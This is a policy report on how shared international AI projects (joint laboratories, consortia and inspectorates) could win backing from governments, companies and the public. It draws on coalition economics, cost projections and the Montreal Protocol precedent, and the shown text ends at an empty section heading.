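# Building support for a shared international AI project among governments, companies and the public

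## What a shared AI project is and what it needs from its backers

A shared AI project is an AI laboratory, training effort or oversight body that several countries fund and govern together, usually with companies. The idea draws on older joint ventures in costly science and industry, above all CERN, the particle physics laboratory that European governments founded in 1954, and Airbus, the aircraft maker that began as a consortium of European states and firms. Researchers have proposed AI versions since at least 2019, and governments have recently begun to act on these proposals. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a laboratory that will use pooled public computing power and private investment, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026).

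Cost is the main reason to share an AI project. Training a frontier model (one at or near the best current performance) costs the same whether one million or one hundred million people later use it, so countries that split the bill can each have a better model than they could buy alone.

Four more terms recur in any discussion of such projects. A *backer* is a government, company or foundation that commits money, computing power, staff or legal authority. The American chip maker AMD is a backer of the European initiative, and Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* describes the founding companies' contribution as a mix of funding, computing time and engineering help. A *champion* spends personal or institutional standing to bring others in. The Italian physicist Edoardo Amaldi did this for CERN, touring Europe to win over governments and academics,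 by the account of Konrad Seifert, who admits that his history is partly inference. (Industrial policy uses the word differently: a "national champion" there is a home company that its government favours.)

A *stakeholder* is anyone who is affected by the project or can help or block it, whether or not they back it. The US government is a stakeholder in every European laboratory that runs on Nvidia chips, because it could attach licence conditions to the chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes this risk. In a *multistakeholder body*, governments, companies and civil society all take part in decisions. One example is the Global Fund, which pays for work against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Governments, companies, foundations, charities and affected communities all have votes on its board. CERN, by contrast, is a multilateral body. Only its member states vote in its council,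 with one vote each, as the London think tank Chatham House explains.

### Laboratory, consortium or inspectorate

Proposals for shared AI projects take three main forms, and people often use one label for very different things.

In a joint laboratory, one organisation does the research for all its members at one site or a few. This is usually called a "CERN for AI", but people who use the name disagree about what the laboratory would do and who would pay for it. Chatham House considers an institute for safety research that would test models built by others, while some want a laboratory that trains its own. According to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, two leaders of a confederation of European AI laboratories, hold that only a treaty-based, publicly governed centre should be called a CERN for AI, and that current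 EU initiatives do not meet that standard. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes combining public and private money under an existing EU legal form and puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years.

Public AI's *An Airbus for AI* (2025) proposes a public-private frontier AI laboratory for countries outside the United States and China. CERN relies on government contributions, but Airbus had a corporate balance sheet, a duty to deliver, and launch customers who placed binding orders, so a project modeled on Airbus needs buyers as well as funders.

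In a distributed consortium, members keep their own machines, staff and data and share defined parts of the work. One technique is federated learning, in which each site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which merges them. The French computing agency GENCI and the University of Bristol already collaborate on it, and *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites their work as proof that countries can pool compute (the computing power that trains and runs models) without moving sensitive data. The paper still favours a few core facilities, because machines perform somewhat better when they are housed together and good researchers need enough colleagues in one place. Consortia also tend to leave nobody answerable for results. Gaia-X, a European plan for a federated cloud, had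 a standards association, little capital and no product for which a single party was responsible, and Brookings notes that it never produced a competitor to the big American cloud companies.

An oversight body sets rules for AI developers and checks whether they follow them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear material, but it builds no models itself. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Haydn Belfield, 2025) outlines an International AI Agency that would spread the benefits of AI and monitor safeguards. It also describes a possible audit, in which the auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a large data centre. A chip busy with an undeclared training run may not answer in time, and the auditor would not learn what the chip was computing.

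### How the form decides who must join

A laboratory meant to reduce its members' dependence on foreign AI succeeds if they end up with a model they control. It can start without the US or China, as the European initiative has, but it needs the US government to tolerate it because most of the chips are American. Japan's Noetra, a national effort with 44 investors, plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia processors, all subject to US export rules. US controls have already interrupted access to AI models. In June 2026 a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Because the company could not check nationality in real time, it suspended both models for everyone until the controls ended.

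A laboratory for safety research needs access to frontier models, including their training data and design. The companies that own the models therefore have to cooperate, or their governments have to compel them. Chatham House doubts that voluntary promises of access will mean much without binding legal requirements.

A body meant to restrain frontier development must include the countries where that development happens. The United States held about 75% of world AI compute in 2025 and China about 15%, by the estimate that Abecassis and colleagues use. Without both countries, inspectors would supervise only the remaining tenth. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which only countries that accept inspection could import the most advanced chips. This gives importers a strong reason to join, but it gives the United States, which leads the export controls, much less reason to open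 its own data centres to inspection. The incentive also weakens as China builds its own chip industry.

Belfield does not want China in a joint *laboratory*. He argues that CERN and the International Space Station could include rivals because their work had little military use, whereas frontier AI is a strategic asset and the risk of theft is very high. He prefers the model of the F-35 fighter programme, in which the United States leads and allies get technology, subcontracts and delivery slots according to what they pay. He concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overruns.

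### What backers supply and who holds it

Companies are spending far more on AI than governments are. Governments may have more to offer a shared project as buyers than through grants. EU public authorities buy roughly €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, far more than any research grant, and a promise to buy a project's output can help it borrow.

American cloud companies hold most of the compute. Middle powers, the countries with real AI resources that cannot keep up with the two leaders on their own, own some public supercomputers, such as Germany's Jupiter with 24,000 processors. They are stronger further up the supply chain, where ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korean firms make the memory.

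Abecassis and colleagues report that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure overstates the talent middle powers have now, because it counts both the researchers a project's members already employ and those it might lure back, such as people who left home and now work in California.

Most of the data that goes into frontier models is public. The expensive part is expert labelling, which AI companies commission and keep private. Manufacturers hold another valuable kind of data, the operating records of factories and machines, which gives Japan and Germany something that software companies lack.

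Only states have the legal authority to sign treaties, license chip exports, compel companies to share information or exempt them from competition law. The exemption matters because rival laboratories that pool their research may well be breaking antitrust rules, which have no exception for safety.

Public consent is harder to identify because voters give it indirectly, through the parliaments that approve budgets and treaties, and they can withdraw it. Belfield thinks advanced AI may bring changes so profound that they could require democratic consent, which no company can provide.

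### The scale of the bill

In November 2025, Abecassis and colleagues projected what a competitor at the frontier would have to pay, in billions of US dollars, for one leading training run and for the hardware of one leading cluster.

| 2025 projection | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading compute cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

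The training and cluster figures are simple extrapolations. The training figure starts from the estimated $480 million cost of xAI's Grok 4 and grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the trend from 2016 to 2024. The cluster figure starts from the $3 billion of hardware behind Grok 3 and grows by a factor of 1.9 a year. The training estimate excludes salaries, and a leading company may pay for several runs and clusters in a year. The numbers could easily be too low. Anthropic's chief executive had expected runs of $5–10 billion by 2026, at least four times the projection. Abecassis and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in the underlying data. Their bar for world compute shows about 1.08 million top-grade chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the rest of the G7, but it includes only clusters in the database of the research group Epoch AI.

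The gap looks wider in 2026. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion this year, compared with the roughly $300 billion that Abecassis and colleagues cited for American companies in 2025. Much of that money goes to serving customers rather than training models, so the total doesn't contradict the projected price of a single cluster, but the competitors could afford a hundred such clusters.

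Europe's plans fall short by the same measure. In July 2026 the European Commission opened a tender for up to seven AI "gigafactories" worth about €30 billion in total, including up to €10 billion of public money. Split evenly across seven sites, that is about $5 billion each, slightly less than the projected cost of the leading cluster of 2026. The first sites should open around the middle of 2028, when the leading cluster would cost four times as much.

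Backers can respond by concentrating the money or choosing a narrower goal. Abecassis and colleagues favour a joint effort to build general models, and point to DeepSeek and Mistral as companies that came close to the frontier on smaller budgets. Brookings proposes that middle powers specialise in AI for factories, power grids and hospitals, where buyers care who controls the system. It estimates that even this would take several hundred billion dollars over several years.

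### Brundage's staged plan

Miles Brundage's essay *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, written around the end of 2024 after he left OpenAI, gives the most developed account of how a joint laboratory might grow into the world's leading AI developer. His plan starts with a small coalition of companies and countries, including the United States, which takes on progressively harder tasks.

1. The members develop secure chips and data centres together, good enough to keep a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) out of the hands of the most capable foreign intelligence services.
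2. They pool safety research. Companies attack one another's models to find flaws, and agree on a common policy for when it is safe to go further. The public has a say on how much risk is acceptable.
3. Only then do they combine computing power and trade secrets to build systems well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the results, mostly as smaller or weaker versions of the best model.

The members would secure their best methods before pooling them, because otherwise reckless outsiders could soon steal them. A large lead over everyone else would also let the project slow down when safety work lagged, which companies in a close race find hard to do. The stages would overlap, and Brundage wants useful spin-offs along the way so that supporters don't have to wait until the end to benefit.

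Participation would grow in small steps. One company might commit 1% of its compute, a second would match it, the first would raise its commitment to 3%, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk alone.

Brundage now thinks the main obstacle to a shared AI project is that nobody has written a detailed plan that addresses doubts about feasibility and shows companies and governments why joining would serve them. When asked at the lecture why the idea was controversial, he talked about the interests it threatened, but he later called that the wrong answer.

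Brundage is probably half right. Since he wrote, the Centre for Future Generations has published an institutional blueprint, and seven governments have signed up to a real laboratory, though with first-phase resources of a little over €1 billion. Better plans do seem to attract backers, at a modest scale. But they have not settled whether the goal is sensible. One co-author of a "CERN for AI" report has since moved away from the idea of a publicly funded effort to compete directly at the frontier, according to a comment on Silicon Continent. Brundage's plan also leaves open the hardest question, how members would sell what the project invents, which most companies would want answered first.

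### Treaty first, or laboratory first

Some people who want binding limits on AI regard the joint laboratory as a distraction. They argue that the world lacks enforcement and political will, and that more research will supply neither. In their view, a laboratory would improve safety only if it absorbed the leading companies and stopped the race among them, which no government is close to arranging. They expect governments to fund only a new laboratory some way behind the leaders, which would add a competitor without restraining anyone. They think countries should first agree on red lines that no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate to verify compliance. As a precedent, they cite the ozone treaties, which began with a broad agreement and added detailed controls later.

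They also cite the nuclear case, which fits less well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts that the IAEA was founded in 1957, eleven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which gave it much of its present role.

The usual reply is that the two efforts complement each other. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a design in which a single international facility carries out the largest training runs. A separate agency verifies that nobody else does so in secret and supervises the release of the facility's models. Belfield's scheme has the same structure and rewards those who join either part with access to advanced chips. In both, concentrating the dangerous work makes inspection easier.

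Inspection also has problems. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the standard criticisms of an "IAEA for AI": the IAEA has struggled to enforce its rules, AI moves faster than diplomacy, private companies hold much of the technology, and no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger. A treaty may therefore take a long time.

That defence works best for the ambitious designs, in which the laboratory and the inspectorate share members and the laboratory replaces competing projects. It is weaker for a catch-up laboratory among middle powers, which does not affect American and Chinese development. Abecassis and colleagues answer that owning a capable model would give the laboratory's members more weight in later negotiations. That may be true, but the laboratory would first have to get close enough to the frontier for the American and Chinese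 governments to care.

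## Choosing the first members

The founders of a shared AI project set its terms, and other countries mostly either accept those terms later or stay out. Organisers therefore have to guess, before anyone signs, how the rest of the world will respond to a given group of founders. Economists have studied this problem for decades, mainly through environmental treaties, and their results are discouraging for projects whose benefits reach everyone.

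### Why coalitions stay small

The first problem is the *free rider*, a party that enjoys the result without paying for it. Nobody can tax a sovereign state the way a government can tax free riders at home, and states may decline to join a treaty or leave one after giving notice. The economist Scott Barrett concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member must do better by staying than by leaving, given how the others would respond.

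Members can threaten to punish a country that leaves, but punishment usually harms the punishers too. The more a country would gain by leaving, the harsher the punishment has to be, and the less credible the threat is. Barrett therefore thinks cooperation is often hardest to achieve where it would do the most good.

The number of countries also matters. Two states that expect to keep dealing with each other can sustain a bargain by answering any breach in kind. With three or more, the remaining members may prefer to renegotiate rather than punish, and a country tempted to leave can foresee this. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models environmental treaties in two ways. In both models, when many countries share a resource, a treaty achieves little more than they would achieve without one.

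### A worked example

Suppose twelve countries (as many as founded CERN) consider a project that costs €10 billion and would be worth €1.5 billion to each of them. Members split the cost equally. The benefits add up to €18 billion, so the project is worth doing.

| Members | Cost to each (€ billion) | Net gain to each (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.67 | −0.17 |
| 7 | 1.43 | 0.07 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
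| 12 | 0.83 | 0.67 |

In the first case, outsiders benefit as much as members do, as they would from published safety research. A group of six countries would lose money and would not build, but a group of seven would. Each of the seven is a *pivotal member*, meaning that the project cannot reach its goal without it. If one left, the other six would give up and it would lose its small gain. An eighth country would gain €0.25 billion as a member but the full €1.5 billion by leaving, because the other seven would build anyway.

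The coalition therefore stops at seven countries. The five outsiders receive €7.5 billion of the €8 billion net gain, and the seven that pay share the remaining €0.5 billion. The arithmetic also doesn't determine which seven join. There are 792 possible groups, and since every country would rather be an outsider, all twelve may wait for the others to join.

A more valuable project does not attract more members. If the project were worth €3 billion to each country, four countries could cover its cost, and the coalition would shrink to four.

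The example is more favorable than the cases that worried Barrett, because the project is all or nothing and seven payers are enough to deliver all of it. Countries can cut pollution or build computing clusters in larger or smaller amounts. If each member instead built a €1 billion cluster for open research, worth €0.3 billion to each of the twelve countries, the same reasoning would limit the coalition to four members. The world would get four clusters and a third of the possible gain.

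If only members can use the result of the €10 billion project, perhaps because the model runs on servers they control, an outsider gets nothing. Each new member gains by joining and lowers everyone else's bill, so all twelve countries join and pay €0.83 billion each. The total net gain is still €8 billion, but the countries share it equally.

But members-only access does not get the project started. A lone founder would have to pay the whole €10 billion, so a situation in which nobody joins is as stable as one in which everybody does. The economist Thomas Schelling used the letter *k* for the size of the smallest group that gains by cooperating even if everyone else stays out, which here is seven. In work on climate negotiations, Geoffrey Heal and Howard Kunreuther described a "tipping set", a group whose commitment makes it worthwhile for all the others to follow, and which can be smaller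 than Schelling's group. Six committed countries would lose money if nobody else joined, but a seventh would gain by joining them, then an eighth, and so on up to twelve. Organisers therefore need to persuade only six governments, provided that those six trust the others to make the same calculation.

### Removing the risk of going first

A *participation threshold* is a rule that commitments bind only once a set number or share of parties has joined. With a threshold of seven in the members-only case, nobody owes anything if six or fewer countries sign. If seven or more sign, each pays at most €1.43 billion for something worth €1.5 billion. A country can no longer lose money by signing, whatever the others do, and it gains nothing by waiting.

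A threshold is less effective when outsiders benefit too. A threshold of seven protects signatories from being left in a group of six, but every country would still prefer that seven others signed. Organisers could make every signature necessary by setting the threshold at twelve. But if eleven countries signed and one refused, the eleven would each gain €0.59 billion by going ahead without it and nothing by sticking to the rule, so they would be tempted to change the rule. A *holdout*, a party that delays or refuses to join in order to win better terms or avoid the cost, can count on that. Only a threshold of seven is credible, because six countries really would give up.

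Treaties are harder to rewrite than this suggests, since national parliaments may have to ratify the change, so a somewhat higher threshold is plausible. Requiring ratification also lets any necessary parliament block the project, which is a serious drawback if the project is urgent.

### Where the example breaks down

These calculations assume that the cost is known. If seven members share the cost of a €10 billion project, an overrun of more than 5% leaves each of them worse off than if they had never signed. Big joint programmes overrun by much more than that, so founders need either more than the minimum number of members or a cap on what each can owe.

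They also depend on what countries can get elsewhere. A government that can rent a good American model values a shared one less. If the project were worth €0.8 billion to each country instead of €1.5 billion, it would fail even if all twelve joined, because their combined benefit would be €9.6 billion, less than the €10 billion cost. If one country valued the project at more than €10 billion, it would build alone, and the others could free ride or ask for access.

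Whether a project can exclude outsiders depends partly on its members' choices and partly on what it produces. Members can keep a model on their own servers, but they lose that control if they publish the weights. Safety research does the most good when other developers use it, and members cannot keep the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe to themselves. A laboratory that builds capable models can therefore offer members something outsiders lack, while a safety institute or an inspectorate mostly produces benefits for everyone and needs to offer some other reward for joining.

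Twelve countries can all use the same finished model, but processor time used by one is unavailable to the others. If members mainly want time on the cluster, each newcomer reduces the others' share unless it brings money or machines, so existing members may prefer to stop admitting countries before all have joined.

Finally, it matters which countries join as well as how many. If a rule requires only that seven countries join, seven small states could meet it and might still lack the money, chips or engineers. The better-known treaties have rules that also take account of members' weight.

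### The Montreal Protocol

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the obvious test of the theory that free riding keeps coalitions small, because it looks like an exception. The ozone layer protects every country whether or not that country helps preserve it, yet the treaty had 170 member states by 2000, according to *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000).

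The treaty had a weighted threshold. Under the text in the British Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), it would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven states or regional organisations had ratified it and together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals. About thirty had ratified it by then. Seven members of the European Community and the Community itself ratified on 16 December 1988, two weeks before the deadline. The threshold seems to have prompted them to act, though the Community members also had their own reason to move together, because the treaty let them meet the consumption limits jointly only if all of them joined.

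A threshold cannot explain the result by itself, because the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change had one too. To take effect, Kyoto needed 55 countries, including industrialised countries responsible for 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, finds that this did little to change countries' behaviour, and that the European Union's offers to do more if others matched it were no more effective. After the United States refused to ratify, Canada and Japan would join only if they received generous credit for the carbon that their forests and soils absorb. Their joining on these terms weakened the treaty. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, recounts that the US Senate approved Montreal unanimously, while President George W. Bush could cite a 95–0 Senate vote in opposing Kyoto.

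### Trade limits and a willing industry

Unlike the Kyoto Protocol, the Montreal Protocol penalized countries for staying out. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could no longer export the chemicals to non-members. A non-member could avoid the import bans only by showing that it met the treaty's limits.

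Barrett explains why other governments believed these threats. Countries that cut production worried that factories would move to countries that hadn't, so an import ban protected their own industries as well as the ozone layer. Members therefore gained from punishing outsiders, which is unusual. Once most large economies had joined, a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers, so joining became attractive for the same reason as in the members-only version of the example. Barrett adds that members never had to ban goods *made with* the chemicals, the hardest of the planned measures to apply, because the threat was enough.

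Belfield proposes the obvious equivalent for AI, which is to deny advanced chips to countries that stay out. The Montreal Protocol's import bans protected members' manufacturers from foreign competitors, whereas members' chipmakers would lose sales under an export ban. The United States has imposed chip export controls anyway, for security reasons, but a coalition could not count on industry to defend them as it might defend an import ban.

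Industry also helped to create the treaty. DuPont, the American company that supplied about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals at issue, had resisted regulation since 1974 but came out in favour of international limits in September 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, reconstruct its reasons from company sources. The common CFCs had become a poor business. Their prices had not risen in real terms for over a decade, and American restrictions on aerosol sprays had cost US producers an estimated 20% of the global market while their European rivals carried on selling. New domestic rules looked likely. DuPont had identified substitutes, but it expected to sell them at five to ten times the price, and customers would not buy them while cheap CFCs remained legal. An international limit would create a market for the substitutes and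 bind the Europeans as well. DuPont's support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage.

DuPont still preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years, and in early March 1988 its chairman said that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. An international panel that included a DuPont scientist then reported that the ozone layer was thinning faster than models predicted. Three weeks after the chairman's statement, DuPont called for a total phase-out, a reversal that the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* described as dramatic.

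DuPont executives said that science alone drove the decision. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that management had already made the choice in 1986, and that the panel's findings only brought the date forward. The two accounts are more compatible than either side suggests, since the new evidence made regulation certain and regulation made the substitutes profitable. DuPont earned less than it had hoped, because Congress took part of the gains with a windfall tax and electronics firms didn't wait for its replacement. They switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them.

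Organisers of an AI project could look for a company in DuPont's position, one that expects rules at home anyway and would rather have its foreign rivals follow them too. They would still need to find out whether such companies exist in AI and what they would ask for.

### Paying for China and India

China and India were not among the founders of the Montreal Protocol, even though the 1987 text let developing countries with low consumption delay cuts for ten years. Both had large populations and growing demand for refrigerators, so the treaty could have failed over time without them. Developing countries argued that industrialised ones, which consumed more than 80% of CFCs, had caused the problem and should pay to solve it.

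At a meeting in London in June 1990 the members gave way. They set up a Multilateral Fund to help developing countries with the costs of changing over, promised easier access to the replacement technology, and agreed to end their own production by 2000. They refused to make technology licensing compulsory, which suited DuPont. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported that India's environment minister, Maneka Gandhi, who had clashed with the industrialised countries during the talks, announced that she would urge her government to join. China had made a similar announcement the day before. Within about a year 17 more countries had joined the treaty, according to a delegate's count in UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. China ratified the London terms in 1991 and India in 1992.

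Down To Earth's *The road ahead* calls the fund pivotal in getting developing countries to ratify. In its early years, the fund allocated $570 million to projects in over 100 countries. China received the most, followed by India with about $40 million.

Barrett is more sceptical. He argues that payments of this kind do not remove the free-rider problem, because rich countries must then be persuaded to keep paying, and each would prefer that the others paid. But the money did make the trade limits fair. Threatening a poor country with trade bans is hard to defend if it cannot afford to comply, and easier once someone offers to cover the cost.

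China and India in effect held out, and they got better terms in 1990 than the founders had offered in 1987, because the founders had by then committed themselves and needed the two countries. Founders who leave out a country they will eventually need should expect to offer it better terms later. Montreal's founders may still have been right not to wait, since talks that tried to settle everything in 1987 might well have produced no treaty.

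Several specialists warn against copying the whole design of the Montreal Protocol, including Pfluger (2010) in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*. Maxwell and Briscoe point out that fewer than half a dozen large producers stood to gain from the ozone rules, while the costs were spread thinly across many users. Climate policy has the opposite pattern, with concentrated costs and scattered benefits. Frontier AI resembles the ozone case in having few producers, but those producers earn their money from the product that a restraint agreement would limit, and nobody has a profitable substitute ready.

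### Middle powers first

Of the four answers to who should start, a group of middle powers is the only one that governments have begun to try. The case for it rests partly on distrust of the United States and China. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes a June 2026 meeting in Ottawa where policy advisers and advocates argued for a new authority separate from the two countries, which many of them regard as locked in a race and uninterested in guardrails. One advocate, back from California, said that people working on frontier models there wanted middle powers to step up because they did not see the American government as a reliable partner. The meeting's rules let reporters publish remarks but not attribute them, so readers can't check how many people the advocate was describing.

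According to the theory, this group has a stronger case than its size suggests. A laboratory can reserve its best models and computing time for members, and in the example, coalitions grow when benefits are reserved this way. Because several middle powers could supply money or talent, few of them can demand special terms by threatening to stay out. The exceptions are countries in the chip supply chain, above all the Netherlands and Taiwan.

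Some doubt that middle powers have enough leverage. One adviser at the Ottawa meeting said "nothing would happen" if Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for a pause in AI development. Carney had urged middle powers to work together in a speech at Davos earlier in the year, and the adviser thought little had come of it. The European initiative has since given supporters of middle-power cooperation a real project, but its founding governments are all European and its first-phase budget would not buy a leading cluster. Founders can shrink a project until a small group can pay for it, but it may then be worth little to the countries they hope to attract.

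Belfield sketches a larger version, in which America's allies build their own project after the United States shuts them out. Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia would together make a serious competitor. He considers this second-best and doubts it would survive American pressure, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on the United States for their defence. He finds it hard to believe that Britain or France would extend a nuclear umbrella to replace American protection. He thinks the project would mainly be useful as leverage to get allies a proper place in an American-led one.

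A middle-power coalition would do well to copy the Montreal Protocol's double threshold by requiring both a minimum number of countries and a minimum amount of money or computing power before the project starts. The first requirement keeps one large member from controlling the project, and the second keeps the project from starting too small to matter.

### The United States and its allies first

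Belfield's preferred project would include the American government, allied democracies and the leading Western AI and chip companies. He compares it with leaving frontier AI to private companies or to a single national programme, and ranks the three on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding a hostile race and resistance to misuse. It comes second on security, behind a national programme, and last on feasibility. The rankings are his own judgement, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

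Some of his arguments go beyond sharing costs. Allies would have to know when a large training run was starting, which would make it hard for one leader to plan a surprise move in secret. Some of that information could also reassure rivals. He also expects safer decisions, because officials would have to explain their plans to partners who could leave. The project could begin with a pilot that orders the next generation of chips in advance and trains one frontier model, and expand only if the pilot works. Like a participation threshold, this limits what each member risks at the start.

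This answer had strong backing at the G7 summit in France in June 2026. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to protect against AI risks, and Carney reportedly agreed that the United States could lead one, according to BetaKit. Leaders also discussed a scheme for "trusted partners", according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Carney is the politician most associated with the middle-power idea, so his acceptance of American leadership suggests that governments think the power lies with the United States. The two companies also have an interest in the outcome, since they would presumably help to run any such project.

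The United States needs its allies less than they need it. American companies already spend more on AI than any group of allies would contribute, so the allies' money would not be decisive. But American companies could not get enough advanced chips without Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese factories. To use this dependence as leverage, the allies would have to threaten a country that guarantees much of their security.

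Under Belfield's plan, the clusters would be in the United States, American security agencies would protect them, and the US government would make the final decisions after consulting its partners. Allies who joined would risk a future administration ending the arrangement. In the worked example, members at least know what they will receive.

### The United States and China first

Restraining frontier AI development requires the United States and China, the two countries that lead it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would make them the first members of its governing Executive Council, with room to add other states later. It is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a likely cause of human extinction.

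Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, Chinese companies would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore propose that the two countries start and then bring in the others. They expect most governments to join once they understand the danger, with help from security guarantees and access to computing infrastructure, and they would use sanctions on those that still refused.

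Barrett's work offers some support for starting with two countries. A pair can sustain a bargain by punishing each other's breaches, but a larger group's threats to do so may not be credible. Two dominant members could also change other countries' incentives, as the large economies did in the Montreal Protocol.

But the proposed rules reach far beyond two countries. The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used, and would require monitoring wherever more than 16 top-grade chips are kept in one place. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Many universities and firms around the world could own that many, so the United States and China would almost immediately need dozens of other governments to cooperate with rules they had not helped write.

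Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposed treaty the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, the world would forgo useful AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also say that the political will does not yet exist, and propose building up to the treaty in stages. Belfield would instead have the allies build a joint project first and negotiate with adversaries last, from a position of strength. This gives Beijing less reason to trust the result, since the allies would arrive with a lead and an established institution. Starting with both the United States and China avoids that problem, but it requires them to agree now, when neither has much to offer the other in return for restraint.

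### Everyone at once, through the UN

A process open to all states from the beginning has a claim to legitimacy because advanced AI will affect even countries with no AI industry, and governments are more likely to respect rules they helped to write. Universal membership also helps any body that restrains AI development, since a country outside it could become what Belfield calls a "compute haven", selling unregulated computing power to anyone who wanted to avoid the rules.

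The objection to including every state comes from the climate treaties. Nearly every state joined the UN's 1992 framework convention on climate change, and Barrett notes that compliance was perfect. But the convention did not oblige anyone to cut emissions. When negotiators insist on including everybody, they tend to weaken the obligations until the most reluctant government can accept them. The AI declarations of 2026 have mostly gathered signatures in the same way.

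Barrett thinks a shallow treaty is sometimes the better choice. If the total cost of reaching a goal falls as more countries take part, as it does with cutting emissions, a modest commitment from every country can achieve more than an ambitious one from a few. Checking AI developers may partly fit this description, because each country that reports its own data centres saves the others some investigation. Training a frontier model doesn't fit it, because the cost stays the same however many states approve of the project. Money, chips and engineers from a few countries would help more than endorsements from all of them.

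Montreal also suggests that organisers can combine a UN process with a small group of founders. The protocol grew out of a general UN convention of 1985 that committed countries to little. Governments responsible for most of the consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals then accepted binding limits first, under a protocol that could take effect without China or India. They left membership open, made staying out expensive, and eventually funded countries that joined late. An inspectorate could copy this only if its first group included the United States and China, but a middle-power laboratory could start without them.

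## Winning over governments

A government can like the idea of a shared AI project and still not pay for it. Its diplomats may sign a declaration that its finance ministry won't fund, or its parliament may reject a treaty that its science minister negotiated. Organisers have to win over several people in each capital, and persuading each one makes it easier to persuade the next.

### Inside a government

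Organisers first need a political champion, a minister or senior official who controls a budget or can get money from whoever does. Canada's bid to host ITER, the international fusion reactor, failed because it had no such champion. A non-profit company formed in 1997 promoted the bid with support from the federal government and Ontario, and was the first to offer a site. But the federal government did not provide the money, and Canada left the project in December 2003. In *Main aspects and lessons from the ITER project governance*, Varandas (2012), who spent two decades in the European delegations to ITER, credits the Canadians with keeping up the project's momentum in those years.

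A head of state's support may not be enough to keep a country in an international project. ITER, the fusion energy project, grew out of a 1985 summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, but Congress controls American spending, and the United States left the project for several years before rejoining in 2003.

Ministers can rarely judge a technical plan themselves, so they also need a technical champion whose judgement they trust. This person is probably harder to find in AI than in physics, because many people who have trained frontier models hold shares in companies that a public project would compete with. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) proposes that each member country appoint a "project czar" of ministerial or state-secretary rank, with a team of specialists like the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute. The team would explain the technology to ministers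 and warn the project before it crossed a political red line.

One ministry then has to take charge of the negotiations and the budget. Science ministers did this for ITER in Europe and Japan, and the Department of Energy did it in the United States. Ministries for science, industry, digital affairs and defence each handle part of AI policy. The choice of ministry is likely to shape what a country asks for, since a science ministry cares most about researchers' access, an industry ministry about contracts and a defence ministry about secrecy.

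Finally, the lead ministry needs a legal form that parliament can approve. A treaty can outlast a change of government, but it is slow. ITER's members signed their treaty in November 2006, and the organisation did not legally exist until October 2007. Leicht proposes something closer to a company, with treasuries as the main early owners and limits on how soon they could withdraw their money. Brookings leaves the form open but proposes that governments support the project as buyers. They could then use money already set aside for public services and avoid some of the votes that a grant or joint borrowing would need.

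### What governments ask for

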